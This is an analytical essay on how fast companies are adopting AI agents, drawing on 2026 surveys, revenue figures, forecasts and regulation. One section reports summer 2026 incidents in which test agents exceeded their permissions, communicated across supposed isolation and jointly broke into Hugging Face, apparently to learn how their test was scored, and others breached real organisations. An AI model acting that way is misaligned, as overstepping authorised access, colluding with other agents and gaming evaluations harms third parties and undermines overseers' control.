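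A buyer and a seller would hardly trust the same agent to negotiate for both, so automating both sides of a negotiation between companies takes at least two agents. Mistakes are also hardest to attribute and reverse between companies. But the other side often has no agent yet. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, and the suppliers still use people. If 20% of buyers and 20% of suppliers had negotiating agents, and they dealt with each other at random, only 4% of negotiations could take place between two agents. If both shares doubled, 16% could. Negotiation between agents would therefore start far more slowly than the use of agents and then grow faster, even if no company worried about the risk.

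## The agent security incidents of summer 2026 and what companies did next

Few companies had deliberately connected their agents by the summer of 2026, but that summer's largest security incident involved hundreds of agents acting together. In July, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, the agents went beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test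 was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

These disclosures mainly concerned agents in testing or training, not products that customers were using. Managers could still reasonably conclude that agents were more likely to exceed their permissions than previously thought. The summer is a useful test of the slow-uptake prediction because perceived risk rose suddenly while the rules for companies that use agents hardly changed. Any new caution is therefore more likely to have come from perceived risk than from regulation.

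### What a sudden fear should change first

In the refund example, when an error costs $300, the agent is worth $7 per task without review and $5.70 with it. Suppose the company's managers also fear that once in 100,000 tasks the agent will do something that costs $500,000, such as entering another company's system. This adds $5 per task to the expected loss, so the unreviewed agent is worth only $2. If a reviewer would stop 90% of such acts, the reviewed agent is still worth $5.20, so the company adds a reviewer and keeps the agent. It would give up the reviewed agent only if the added loss before review reached $57 per task, more than eleven times the $5 assumed here.

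A reviewer who sees only the proposed refund might not notice what else the agent had done. Review would not help then, and the company would do better to cut the agent's internet access. Either way, a shock of this size is likely to reduce agents' autonomy well before it reduces the number of companies using them.

### VentureBeat's surveys

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys people at companies about how they test their agents. One question asks whether they would let an agent change code or systems in production (live systems that customers and staff rely on) if it had passed automated tests but no person had checked the change. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among respondents at organisations with autonomous agents, the share who allowed some changes of this kind or planned to within a year fell from 75% in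 July to 56% in August.

The samples were small. August's wave had 140 respondents, of whom 84%, or about 118, worked at organisations that deploy autonomous agents. July's wave had 108 respondents, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's summary that doesn't give the number with agents. If that share was also 84%, there were about 91. The standard error of the difference is then

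√(0.75 × 0.25 / 91 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 118) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 percentage points. The fall of 19 points therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 32 points. The margin changes by less than a point if all 108 of July's respondents had agents, or only 70 did. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But the formula assumes two random samples from the same population. VentureBeat instead surveyed separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members in July and August, so the August respondents may have been more cautious to begin with.

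The one known difference between the groups is that final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53% of the sample in August and 44% in July. This can't explain the fall, because decision-makers were the more permissive group in both months, so having more of them should have raised the total. The permissive share among decision-makers fell from 88% to 61%. If they were as likely as other respondents to work at organisations with agents, the share among everyone else fell from about 65% to 50%, and August's total would have been 55% with July's mix of respondents.

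In the same survey, the share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely adopt business software that quickly, so part of the rise probably came from a change in who answered. That change may also explain part of the fall in autonomy.

The June wave helps to show whether July was unusual. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) gives the answers of 157 people as shares of all respondents, including those without autonomous agents. Plumb gives August's answers on the same basis, which allows a direct comparison:

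| Production changes without human review | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow them for low-risk agents | 34% | 27% |
| Working towards them within a year | 33% | 20% |
| Rule them out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |
| No autonomous agents, or unsure | 12% | 18% |

If everyone in June's last row had no autonomous agents, 75% of the remaining respondents allowed or planned unreviewed changes, the same as in July. If they were all unsure, the share was 66%. July's share was therefore at most nine points higher than June's, and the drop came in August.

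Most of the drop was in the share of organisations working towards allowing unreviewed changes, which fell by 13 points, with a margin of error of about 10. The share already allowing them fell by 7 points, also with a margin of about 10, so it may not have fallen at all. Companies seem to have shelved plans to remove human approval more often than they restored approval they had already removed. Among organisations with agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

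When VentureBeat asked which investment in reliability would grow most, 31% chose human review in July and 30% in August. This also suggests that some companies were bringing reviewers back, since keeping existing reviewers wouldn't require a larger budget.

The August fall could also be unrelated to the incidents. Plumb points out that the data do not establish a cause. The July survey may include answers given after Hugging Face's disclosure, and many of the August answers may have come before METR's report on 26 August. Companies had also had problems with their own agents. In August, 61% of respondents who test agents before release said that at least one had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers, compared with about 54% in June on the same basis, though chance could explain the difference.

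Such failures don't seem to have made companies more cautious before August. In July, companies that had experienced one were moving faster than others to remove human review, as Renascence describes. The failures may not have made them bolder, since a company with many agents has both more opportunities to fail and more reason to automate its approvals. Still, the July pattern makes companies' own failures a less convincing explanation of August's fall than the news from OpenAI and Anthropic.

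The figures by company size also don't suggest that the most heavily regulated organisations were the most careful. In June, 70% of respondents at companies with at least 2,500 employees allowed or planned unreviewed changes, compared with 64% at smaller ones, according to VentureBeat. Only 57 respondents came from the larger companies, so the difference means little.

Suppliers' surveys from the same weeks are more positive. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) reports that 90% of 1,000 IT decision-makers trusted agents' work or would trust it. The fieldwork began on 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents. In a survey for the cloud consultancy Caylent, *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), only 2% of 200 leaders said they would not accept autonomous changes under any conditions.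 But the others may have had in mind conditions their company will never meet. Neither survey has an earlier wave, so neither can show whether attitudes changed.

The most recent evidence also covers only one point in time. In a November study of large American firms, PYMNTS found that 89% used agents but only 20% would let them complete tasks, whether with approval or alone. That share is much lower than VentureBeat's 56%, even though the PYMNTS figure includes tasks that a person approves. The questions and samples differ too much for the gap to show a further fall since August.

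### Revenue from July to November

If many companies had switched off their agents, the revenue of the two largest sellers should show it. Most reports give a run rate, which converts a recent month's revenue into a yearly figure. The run rates below are unaudited, come mostly from unnamed people, and include revenue from chatbots. The two companies also count revenue differently.

Anthropic is the better indicator because, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), it charges most customers by how much they use, so a customer that stops using an agent soon stops paying for it. Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Growth in the second quarter had been more than 140%.

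That is a sharp slowdown, but the disclosures did not necessarily frighten customers. First-half revenue of $16.3 billion implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or an annual rate of $46 billion. Reuters, citing a source, reported that the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Reaching that level from the second-quarter rate took growth of about 15% a month.

If Anthropic's revenue had kept growing at 15% a month after the end of July, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.5 billion. If growth had stopped on 31 July, the total would have been about $15.9 billion, and a fall in use would have made it lower still. The reported $17 billion is closer to the first projection. These projections are rough because they rely on a run rate from an unnamed source, which may not match how Anthropic counts revenue in its accounts, but they make a general retreat in August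 and September unlikely.

Total revenue is a poor guide to what the typical company did, though. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to September. Many smaller companies could have cut back without much effect on the total.

OpenAI's figures are less reliable. In mid-August *The Business Times* reported a run rate above $40 billion, and on 29 September Axios put it near $70 billion. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that the second figure later fell to $50 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment. Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, but both The Straits Times and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* rely on one unnamed person for this. Business customers provided more than half of the total, which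 Blake attributes partly to coding agents. OpenAI had cut its prices, so customers' use may have grown faster than its revenue.

OpenAI's growth then seems to have stopped. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If it had kept growing at the third quarter's pace of about 14% a month, its run rate would have reached $65 billion.

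This pause came more than two months after the first disclosures, which is late for a reaction to them. The timing fits September's news better, but a general loss of confidence in agents should have hurt Anthropic too, and by Amplifying's count, use of Claude Code was still growing in late November. Customers moving to a competitor, price cuts and a shortage of new models from OpenAI could all explain the flat revenue without any fear of agents.

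### What the developers held back

The incidents could also slow uptake if developers withheld models, even if buyers became no more cautious. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. The largest run it had planned stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reported.

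OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

However, buyers kept the agents they already had, and new models continued to arrive. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The pauses mostly affected what companies could buy later. They can't explain the answers VentureBeat collected in August, because expecting a weaker supply of new models gives a company no reason to add human approval to its current agents.

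A delayed model might even bring some purchases forward. A company that had put off a project until GPT-6.1 Astra came out no longer has a release date to wait for, and may decide to start with the agents already on sale. But a company whose project needs an agent that makes fewer mistakes has to wait longer. In sales figures, companies of the first kind would look unworried by the incidents, and companies of the second kind would look frightened by them.

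A developer's decision to withhold a model also affects every customer at once, unlike a single buyer's decision to wait. An insurer with low-risk uses for GPT-6.1 Astra, such as sorting its own documents, could not choose to accept the risk. Withholding models therefore probably most affects the companies that would otherwise have moved fastest, and makes little difference to those that planned to wait a year anyway.

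### The official response

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It covers companies that develop AI models or make chips for them, and imposes no duties on businesses, such as banks and retailers, that use agents.

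On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so it was not a response to that incident. It might eventually lead to action against a developer, but it places no new obligations on companies that use agents.

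In October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. A few weeks earlier, Trump had said that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act before the incidents. The law applies to developers of the most capable models and takes effect in January 2027.

Deployers in the EU gained time when the postponement of the high-risk duties took effect, eleven days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Parliament had approved the postponement before the disclosure. UK banks and insurers remained subject to existing laws.

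Companies may still have expected stricter rules. OpenAI itself called for mandatory national regulation in September. A manager who in August shelved a plan to let agents make changes without human review might have been thinking of a future law as well as a future accident. There was no new rule to obey, but plans to remove human review are easy to postpone, so even an unlikely law would be a good reason to wait.

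### Use continued while plans for autonomy shrank

The incidents do not appear to have reduced companies' use of agents by the end of September. Anthropic's revenue continued to grow, and the share of VentureBeat's respondents who had no autonomous agents, or were unsure whether they did, rose from 12% to 18%, a change within the margin of error. OpenAI's flat autumn could be a delayed effect, but there are better explanations.

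The incidents probably reduced the autonomy that companies planned to give their agents. This conclusion depends on one small survey with a changing sample, which asked about changes to live systems. An agent with broad access could do a lot of damage there, and the incidents involved agents entering other organisations' systems, so managers may have become much more cautious about this work than about agents that answer customers' questions. The evidence is too weak to show whether the autonomy that agents already had rose or fell.

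Even a real fall in August may not last. Companies were unusually optimistic in July, when 13% of VentureBeat's respondents said they fully trusted automated evaluation, up from 5% in June. After Uber's fatal crash in 2018, Waymo still opened a driverless service nearby two years later. A company that in August postponed letting agents make changes without review can resume that plan once the news fades or its own agents have a good record.

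The developers have better data on this than any survey. Anthropic could compare how often the same Claude Code customers approved each action in the weeks before 16 July and after 30 July, separately for people who work on live systems and people who work on test copies. If approvals rose only for live systems, fear of damage would be the likely reason. If they rose equally for both, a cause such as a change to the product's default settings would be more likely.

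## Company surveys and published forecasts that could test the prediction

Developers don't publish their approval logs, so most claims about the pace of uptake are based on surveys of managers. A survey can show a trend only if similar people answer the same question more than once, and few surveys about agents meet that condition. The consulting firm McKinsey comes closest, with comparable figures for 2025 and 2026.

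### McKinsey's figures for 2025 and 2026

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. It defines agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which is close to the loop that Reid and colleagues describe. Respondents reported their own companies' progress with agents, and companies with revenue of at least $1 billion had moved much further in a year than smaller ones.

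| Furthest stage reached with agents | Large, 2025 | Large, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling in at least one function | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Piloting | 18% | 17% | 14% | 18% |
| Experimenting | 25% | 16% | 23% | 19% |
| Not using agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

The share of large companies with no agents fell by only three percentage points. Most of the growth in scaling seems to have come from companies that were experimenting in 2025, so a count of companies with agents would not have shown it.

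The 2026 figures for large companies come from 595 people. If the 2025 sample was about the same size, the 13-point rise has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output, which widens the margin, but chance is still unlikely to explain the whole rise. The survey closed more than five weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion, so the figures don't reflect any reaction to it.

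Large companies usually answer to more regulators and have bigger compliance departments than small ones, yet they are scaling agents faster. This suggests that compliance departments aren't the main obstacle. The rules themselves could still be an obstacle, because large companies can spread the cost of meeting them over more work.

The figures by sector are less reliable. They show the share of respondents whose companies were scaling agents in four business functions:

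| Sector | Respondents | IT | Knowledge management | Software engineering | Marketing and sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 208 | 23% | 19% | 31% | 16% |
| Media and telecoms | 79 | 18% | 21% | 16% | 13% |
| Financial institutions | 158 | 17% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| Insurance | 44 | 7% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Healthcare providers and payers | 52 | 11% | 6% | 11% | 2% |
| All sectors | | 12% | 11% | 10% | 8% |

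Banks and other financial institutions were ahead of the average in IT and knowledge management, even though regulators supervise them closely. Insurers were behind in IT, but their 7% is only three of 44 people, and the 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19% includes both the average and the figure for banks. The rankings also change a lot between years. In 2025 insurance led every sector in using agents for marketing and sales, according to McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*. A year later it was behind technology, media and banking. Insurers may have pulled back, but more likely a few different people answered the survey.

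Risk, legal and compliance departments were also slow, with only 5% of respondents scaling agents there. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports the same share for strategy and corporate finance and for supply-chain management, and 3% for manufacturing. Uptake was just as low in supply-chain management, where few regulations govern how a company manages its stock, so low uptake in legal departments is weak evidence that the law is the obstacle.

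### A curve through two points

The S-curve formula from earlier turns McKinsey's two figures for large companies into a forecast. If every large company will eventually scale agents, the log-odds rose by

ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.405 + 0.995 ≈ 0.59

If the surveys are treated as a year apart, the growth rate k is 0.59 a year. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, so large companies would reach 80% after (1.39 + 0.405)/0.59 ≈ 3 years, in mid-2029. The midpoints of the two surveys were actually a little over ten months apart, which raises k to 0.69 and brings the date forward to the end of 2028. A rate of 0.69 is far above the 0.25 that *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* reports for AI of every kind, and somewhat below its assumed rate of 0.85 for agents.

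Two points always fit a two-parameter curve perfectly, so the good fit is no evidence that the curve is right. Other assumptions fit the same two points just as well and give very different futures:

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Share scaling in spring 2027 | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100%, central estimate | 0.69 | 57% | End of 2028 |
| Ceiling of 100%, low end of the margin of error | 0.40 | 50% | Late 2030 |
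| Ceiling of 100%, high end of the margin of error | 0.97 | 64% | Spring 2028 |
| Ceiling of 60% | 1.04 | 51% | Never |
| Ceiling of 50% | 1.43 | 47% | Never |

A third survey in 2027 would rule out some of these curves, but a result of 50% would fit both slow growth towards 100% and fast growth towards 60%. Those two cases have opposite implications for a company selling agents in 2030.

The same method gives unreliable results for smaller companies. A rise from 21% to 22% puts them at 80% in the 2060s. But the published figures are rounded, so the true shares could have been 21.4% and 21.6%, which would make the date more than a century later. Scaling among smaller companies probably hardly changed in those ten months, and the next ten could bring a small rise or a large one.

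### Why other surveys give such different answers

McKinsey's survey found that in 2026, 40% of large companies were scaling agents, 57% were at least piloting them and 73% were at least experimenting. Any of these figures could be reported in a headline as the share of companies "using AI agents".

Other surveys also differ in whom they ask. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveys American business leaders every quarter, and its *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that 53% were deploying agents in the spring. In KPMG Canada's *Canadian business leaders expect agentic AI to reshape the workforce* (2026), 77% of respondents already used agents to "assist with tasks". The research and advisory company Gartner (2025) found that 81% of marketing-technology leaders were piloting agents or had implemented them. The 89% mentioned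 earlier is PYMNTS's figure for November 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, spring 2026 | 595 people at large companies worldwide | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| KPMG, spring 2026 | 204 leaders of large US companies | Deploying agents | 53% |
| KPMG Canada, published May 2026 | 306 executives | Using agents to assist with tasks | 77% |
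| Gartner, published October 2025 | Marketing-technology leaders | Piloting or having implemented agents | 81% |
| PYMNTS, November 2026 | Large US companies | Using agentic AI | 89% |
| PYMNTS, November 2026 | The same companies | Would let agents complete tasks, with approval or alone | 20% |

The two PYMNTS figures are far apart because 78% of the companies would limit agents to looking things up in company directories. Such an agent might search, read the result and search again, which could meet a loose definition of an agent but not McKinsey's, which also requires a system to act in the real world. An earlier survey of 60 technology executives found the same restriction at every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions*. None of the firms fully allowed agents to act alone. Few special rules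 govern a wholesaler's use of agents, so something other than regulation must explain most of this caution.

CIO Dive reports that the share of companies deploying agents in KPMG's US survey series rose from 11% to 33% and then 42% over the first three quarters of 2025. In the fourth quarter it fell to 26%. Accounting Today's *Agentic AI deployments more than doubled over 2025* gives KPMG's explanation, that leaders had become stricter about what counts as an agent. By the next quarter the share was 55%. If KPMG is right, a stricter definition lowered the result by 16 points, more than the entire rise among large companies in the McKinsey survey. Chance may also have contributed, as only 130 leaders answered in the fourth quarter.

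KPMG's figures for multi-agent systems are even harder to follow. In June it reported that the share of companies coordinating several agents across workflows had doubled from 9% to 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026. In September it reported that 25% were using multi-agent systems, up from 6% in each of the two previous quarters. The second-quarter share was therefore either 18% or 6%, depending on the answer category. The September summary also describes the 25% both as companies that "have deployed" multi-agent systems and as companies "developing or deploying" them. KPMG's global survey, *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), put the first-quarter share coordinating several agents at 27%, three times the American figure. KPMG's numbers therefore can't show that use of multi-agent systems rose sharply in the summer.

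The September release includes results that bear on the July incidents. The share of American leaders confident that they could manage AI risks rose from 57% to 73%, and the share building, testing or deploying agents rose from 53% to 62%. If both samples had about 200 people, the nine-point rise in the second figure is within the margin of error. It still shows no sign of a retreat from agents, which fits the evidence from Anthropic's revenue.

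The Avanade survey gives the highest figures for autonomy, but there is reason to doubt them. Besides the 54% who said that text and code tools could work without routine review, Help Net Security reports 59% for chatbots and virtual agents, and 56% each for predictive models, language processing and robotic process automation (older software that repeats fixed steps). These technologies work very differently, and robotic process automation is normally designed to run unattended. The similar answers suggest that respondents gave a general impression of their company's AI instead of considering each technology separately.

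Most sponsors also sell products or services related to AI agents. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) describes a survey by CrewAI, which sells software for building agents. All 500 executives said they planned to use agents more this year, so their answers can't distinguish fast adopters from slow ones. Consultancies have mixed incentives because they can sell help with both adopting agents and controlling them.

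Survey answers about plans deserve particular scepticism. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their company's workforce over the next year. In the 2026 survey, only 14% said it had. McKinsey found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who answered doesn't explain the gap. These questions were about employment, but the same managers could easily be as wrong about their plans for agents.

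### When companies say that regulation holds them back

How often companies name regulation as a barrier depends on the options a survey gives them. In the Avanade survey, 36% put "security, governance or regulatory concerns" among the biggest barriers to becoming a leader in AI. Because that option combines three concerns, the share who had regulation in mind could be anywhere from almost none to all of the 36%.

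In spring 2026, KPMG asked 100 American banking leaders what made it hard to deploy agents. The biggest challenges it lists are data readiness (63%), the complexity of agentic systems (49%), a lack of skills in human oversight (41%), employees' resistance (36%) and weak understanding of AI's costs (30%). Regulation isn't among them, though banks should be the most likely to complain about rules. The lack of oversight skills may partly reflect regulation, because a bank needs people who can supervise an agent if its regulator expects supervision. But most of these obstacles would remain without bank regulators.

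PYMNTS's *Regulatory Concerns Temper Agentic AI Adoption Across the Tech Sector* reports a phone survey of 60 heads of product at large American companies but, despite its headline, gives no figure for how many named regulation. It reports that 42% of technology firms were exploring how to use agents in their operations, compared with fewer than 4% of goods producers and no services firms. Three quarters of technology firms called themselves extremely familiar with agents, about twice the share in the other sectors. Unfamiliarity explains the gap in exploration at least as well as regulation does.

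When a company reports a barrier, its answer may also reflect how much it uses AI rather than how much the barrier slows it. McKinsey asked whether operating costs had constrained companies' use of AI, and 20% said yes. The share was highest, at 25%, in technology, the sector that uses agents most. Among the companies that gained most from AI, 18% said costs had limited their coding agents, compared with 6% of the rest. Costs clearly didn't make these companies slow adopters, since they ran into the limit by using so much AI. Complaints about regulation could follow the same pattern, because a company that has never tried letting an agent decide on loans has no reason to know which rules apply.

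A cheap survey could test for these problems by showing half of its respondents one combined answer for security, governance and law, and the other half a separate answer for each. If 36% chose the combined answer but only 8% chose law on its own, earlier surveys would have greatly overstated the role of regulation. McKinsey could also repeat its question about costs word for word with "regulation" in place of "operating costs", and ask which use of AI the company had limited and which law was responsible. Naming the law and the cancelled project would be far better evidence than ticking a box.

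Researchers could then check the survey answers against changes in the law. If companies name a rule as the obstacle, their behaviour should change after a government relaxes it. UK financial firms still called data protection their largest regulatory burden months after the law on automated decisions changed, so companies can keep complaining about a rule for a while after it is relaxed.

Caution and uptake can also grow together. CIO Dive reports that in the third quarter of 2025, the share of companies deploying agents rose from 33% to 42%, while the share limiting agents' access to sensitive data rose from 45% to 63%. More leaders also had people oversee agents because they didn't trust them, as we would expect from the refund example.

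### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner (2025) predicted in June that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of "escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls". Regulation isn't one of these reasons, and only the last has much to do with risk. Gartner also blamed immature models and "agent washing", where vendors relabel chatbots and older automation as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors sold real agents. If the forecast comes true because companies drop relabelled chatbots, it won't show that regulation or risk slowed the uptake of real agents.

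Uptake can also be fast when the cancellation rate is high. A company that starts 20 projects and cancels eight still has 12, more than a cautious company that starts five and keeps them all.

The forecast is hard to score because Gartner doesn't specify which projects it covers. Suppose companies cancel projects at a steady rate of about 18% a year. By the end of 2027, they will have cancelled about 40% of the projects that were under way in June 2025, almost exactly as forecast. But if the number of new projects doubles every year, most of the projects started by then will be recent. Companies will have cancelled only about 23% of them all, and the forecast will look much too high. Gartner also gives no baseline for comparison. Companies abandon many ordinary software projects too, and a 40% cancellation rate would mean little if it were close to the usual one.

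Survey figures that seem to confirm the forecast don't measure the share of projects cancelled. Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026) reports that nearly half of business leaders told KPMG in the second quarter of 2026 that they had already scaled back agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. But a company can scale back agents without cancelling a project, and a company that does cancel one may keep the rest. If every company had ten projects and half of the companies dropped one each, they would have cancelled 5% of all projects.

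To test Gartner's forecast properly, a researcher would have to ask a fixed group of companies to list their agent projects as of June 2025, then record which had been cancelled by the end of 2027 and the main reason for each. The reasons would be more useful than the total. If two thirds of the cancelled projects had cost too much and one in twenty had met a legal objection, Gartner could be right about the cancellations while the prediction that regulation and risk will slow uptake was wrong about their cause.

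Gartner also made forecasts that imply rapid uptake. In its June release, it predicted that by 2028 agentic AI would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, up from none in 2024, and that 33% of business software applications would include it, up from less than 1%. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include "task-specific AI agents" as early as the end of 2026. This higher share, at least a year sooner, is consistent with the June forecast only if task-specific agents are easier to achieve than what the June release called agentic AI.

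Researchers could check the forecasts about software by testing widely sold business applications for agents. Those forecasts only cover what vendors include, though, and a company may leave the agent in its accounting program switched off for years. The forecast about decisions matters most for autonomy, but nobody counts the decisions people make in a working day, and a count would include sorting an email and approving a loan as one decision each.

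### Official targets, scenarios and expert panels

China has set a target for AI agent use, but it is a policy goal rather than a forecast and would be a weak test of the prediction. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that calls for use of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The target combines agents with devices such as phones and doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to people, companies or machines. China could therefore meet it through phone sales, with hardly any companies giving agents real work. Officials who have to reach a target also have a reason to count generously.

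The target still matters for the prediction because subsidies and pressure on state-owned companies could make agents spread faster than they would in an unregulated market. Comparing China with Europe would then mix the effect of Chinese promotion with the effect of European restriction.

The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, describes four possible futures in *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, combining high or low adoption with more or less capable agents. The report gives no figures or probabilities, so no outcome could prove it wrong. It is useful because it lists the signs that would show which future had arrived.

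Two of the futures have low adoption. In "scarce, simple agents", companies distrust agents because they make too many mistakes, and use them mostly where errors matter little. In "agents in waiting", the agents work well and pilots succeed, but wider use doesn't follow. Organisations think the legal, compliance and reputational risks outweigh the gains, especially in highly regulated sectors. This future is close to the slow-uptake prediction, but the ICO also gives rising costs, public distrust and the time companies need to reorganise as possible reasons for it. Low adoption of agents that work well would therefore rule out poor reliability as the explanation, but leave several others besides regulation.

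Pilot results distinguish these two futures. If most pilots fail their own tests, reliability is the likely obstacle. If pilots pass but companies don't extend them, something else is the obstacle. Employees' secret use of agents is a poor indicator because the ICO expects it in both futures.

In late 2026, most large companies use agents but let them do little alone. That is closer to the third future, "just good enough to be everywhere", than to either of the other two. In that future, limited agents are common and people authorise their work task by task. The ICO expects such agents to fail often and checking their work to be expensive.

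Researchers can check expert forecasts against actual adoption. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about adoption in 2030. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with about 18% of American working hours, and self-driving cars to provide about 20% of American ride-hailing trips. The first forecast covers chatbots as well as agents and doesn't distinguish between supervised and unsupervised use. The second is more relevant, because robotaxis act alone and often need permits. If robotaxis provided only 10% of trips nationally but well over 20% in cities that allowed them, while New York and similar states still required drivers, regulation would be a likely cause of the shortfall. If the share were also 10% in cities that allowed them, the experts would have been too optimistic about the technology or the market.

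### Tests for each of the three claims

A fair test of any of the three claims in the slow-uptake prediction needs a measure, a comparison, a date and the results that would count for or against the claim, all agreed in advance.

| Claim | Measure | Comparison | When | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake is slow | Large companies scaling agents, in McKinsey's survey | 40% in spring 2026 | Spring 2027 | 46% or less | 57% or more |
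| Uptake is slow | Smaller companies scaling agents, in McKinsey's survey | 22% in spring 2026 | Spring 2027 | 27% or less | 36% or more |
| Rules are a cause | EU companies' use of agents to rank job applicants | Their use of agents to match invoices, and the same gap in the UK | The years before and after 2 December 2027 | Hiring agents fall behind only in the EU | No new gap, or the same gap in the UK |
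| Rules are a cause | Autonomy of UK financial firms' agents in lending and claims | Autonomy in trading | Next Bank of England survey, probably 2028 | Only lending and claims gain autonomy | All gain alike, or none does |
| Risk is a cause | Share of agents' work that nobody reviews | The same companies before their insurers excluded AI errors | Each policy renewal | The share falls soon after renewal | No change |
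| More autonomy is held back more | Companies that let agents act without approval | The same companies' overall use of agents | At least two surveys of one fixed group | Unapproved action grows more slowly in log-odds | It grows as fast or faster |
| More agents are held back more | Insurers using teams of agents to decide customers' claims | The same insurers using teams to summarise reports for staff | Any time | Teams common for summaries and rare for claims | Equally common for both |

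The numbers for McKinsey's survey come from the S-curve. If agents spread as slowly as AI as a whole has in McKinsey's surveys (k = 0.25), the share will rise in a year from 40% to 46% among large companies and from 22% to 27% among smaller ones. With k at 0.69, the central estimate for large companies, the shares will reach 57% and 36%. A result in between should count as inconclusive, particularly as each survey has a margin of error of about four points for large companies. These limits are a convention, and somebody who thinks the technology would allow every company to use agents by 2028 would call even 57% slow.

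Uptake could be fast among large companies, passing 57%, but slow among smaller ones, staying near 22%. Averaging the two groups would hide this difference. It would be more useful to find out whether smaller companies lack money, staff or legal advice.

The insurance test separates risk from regulation better than the others. Policies renew at different times, so an American insurer's clause excluding AI errors might reach one company in February and a similar company in November. Both would face the same laws and have access to the same models. If the first adds reviewers in the spring and the second doesn't until winter, the change in who pays for errors probably explains the difference. However, insurers may single out the companies they consider riskiest, so researchers should compare only companies whose insurers added the clause for every customer.

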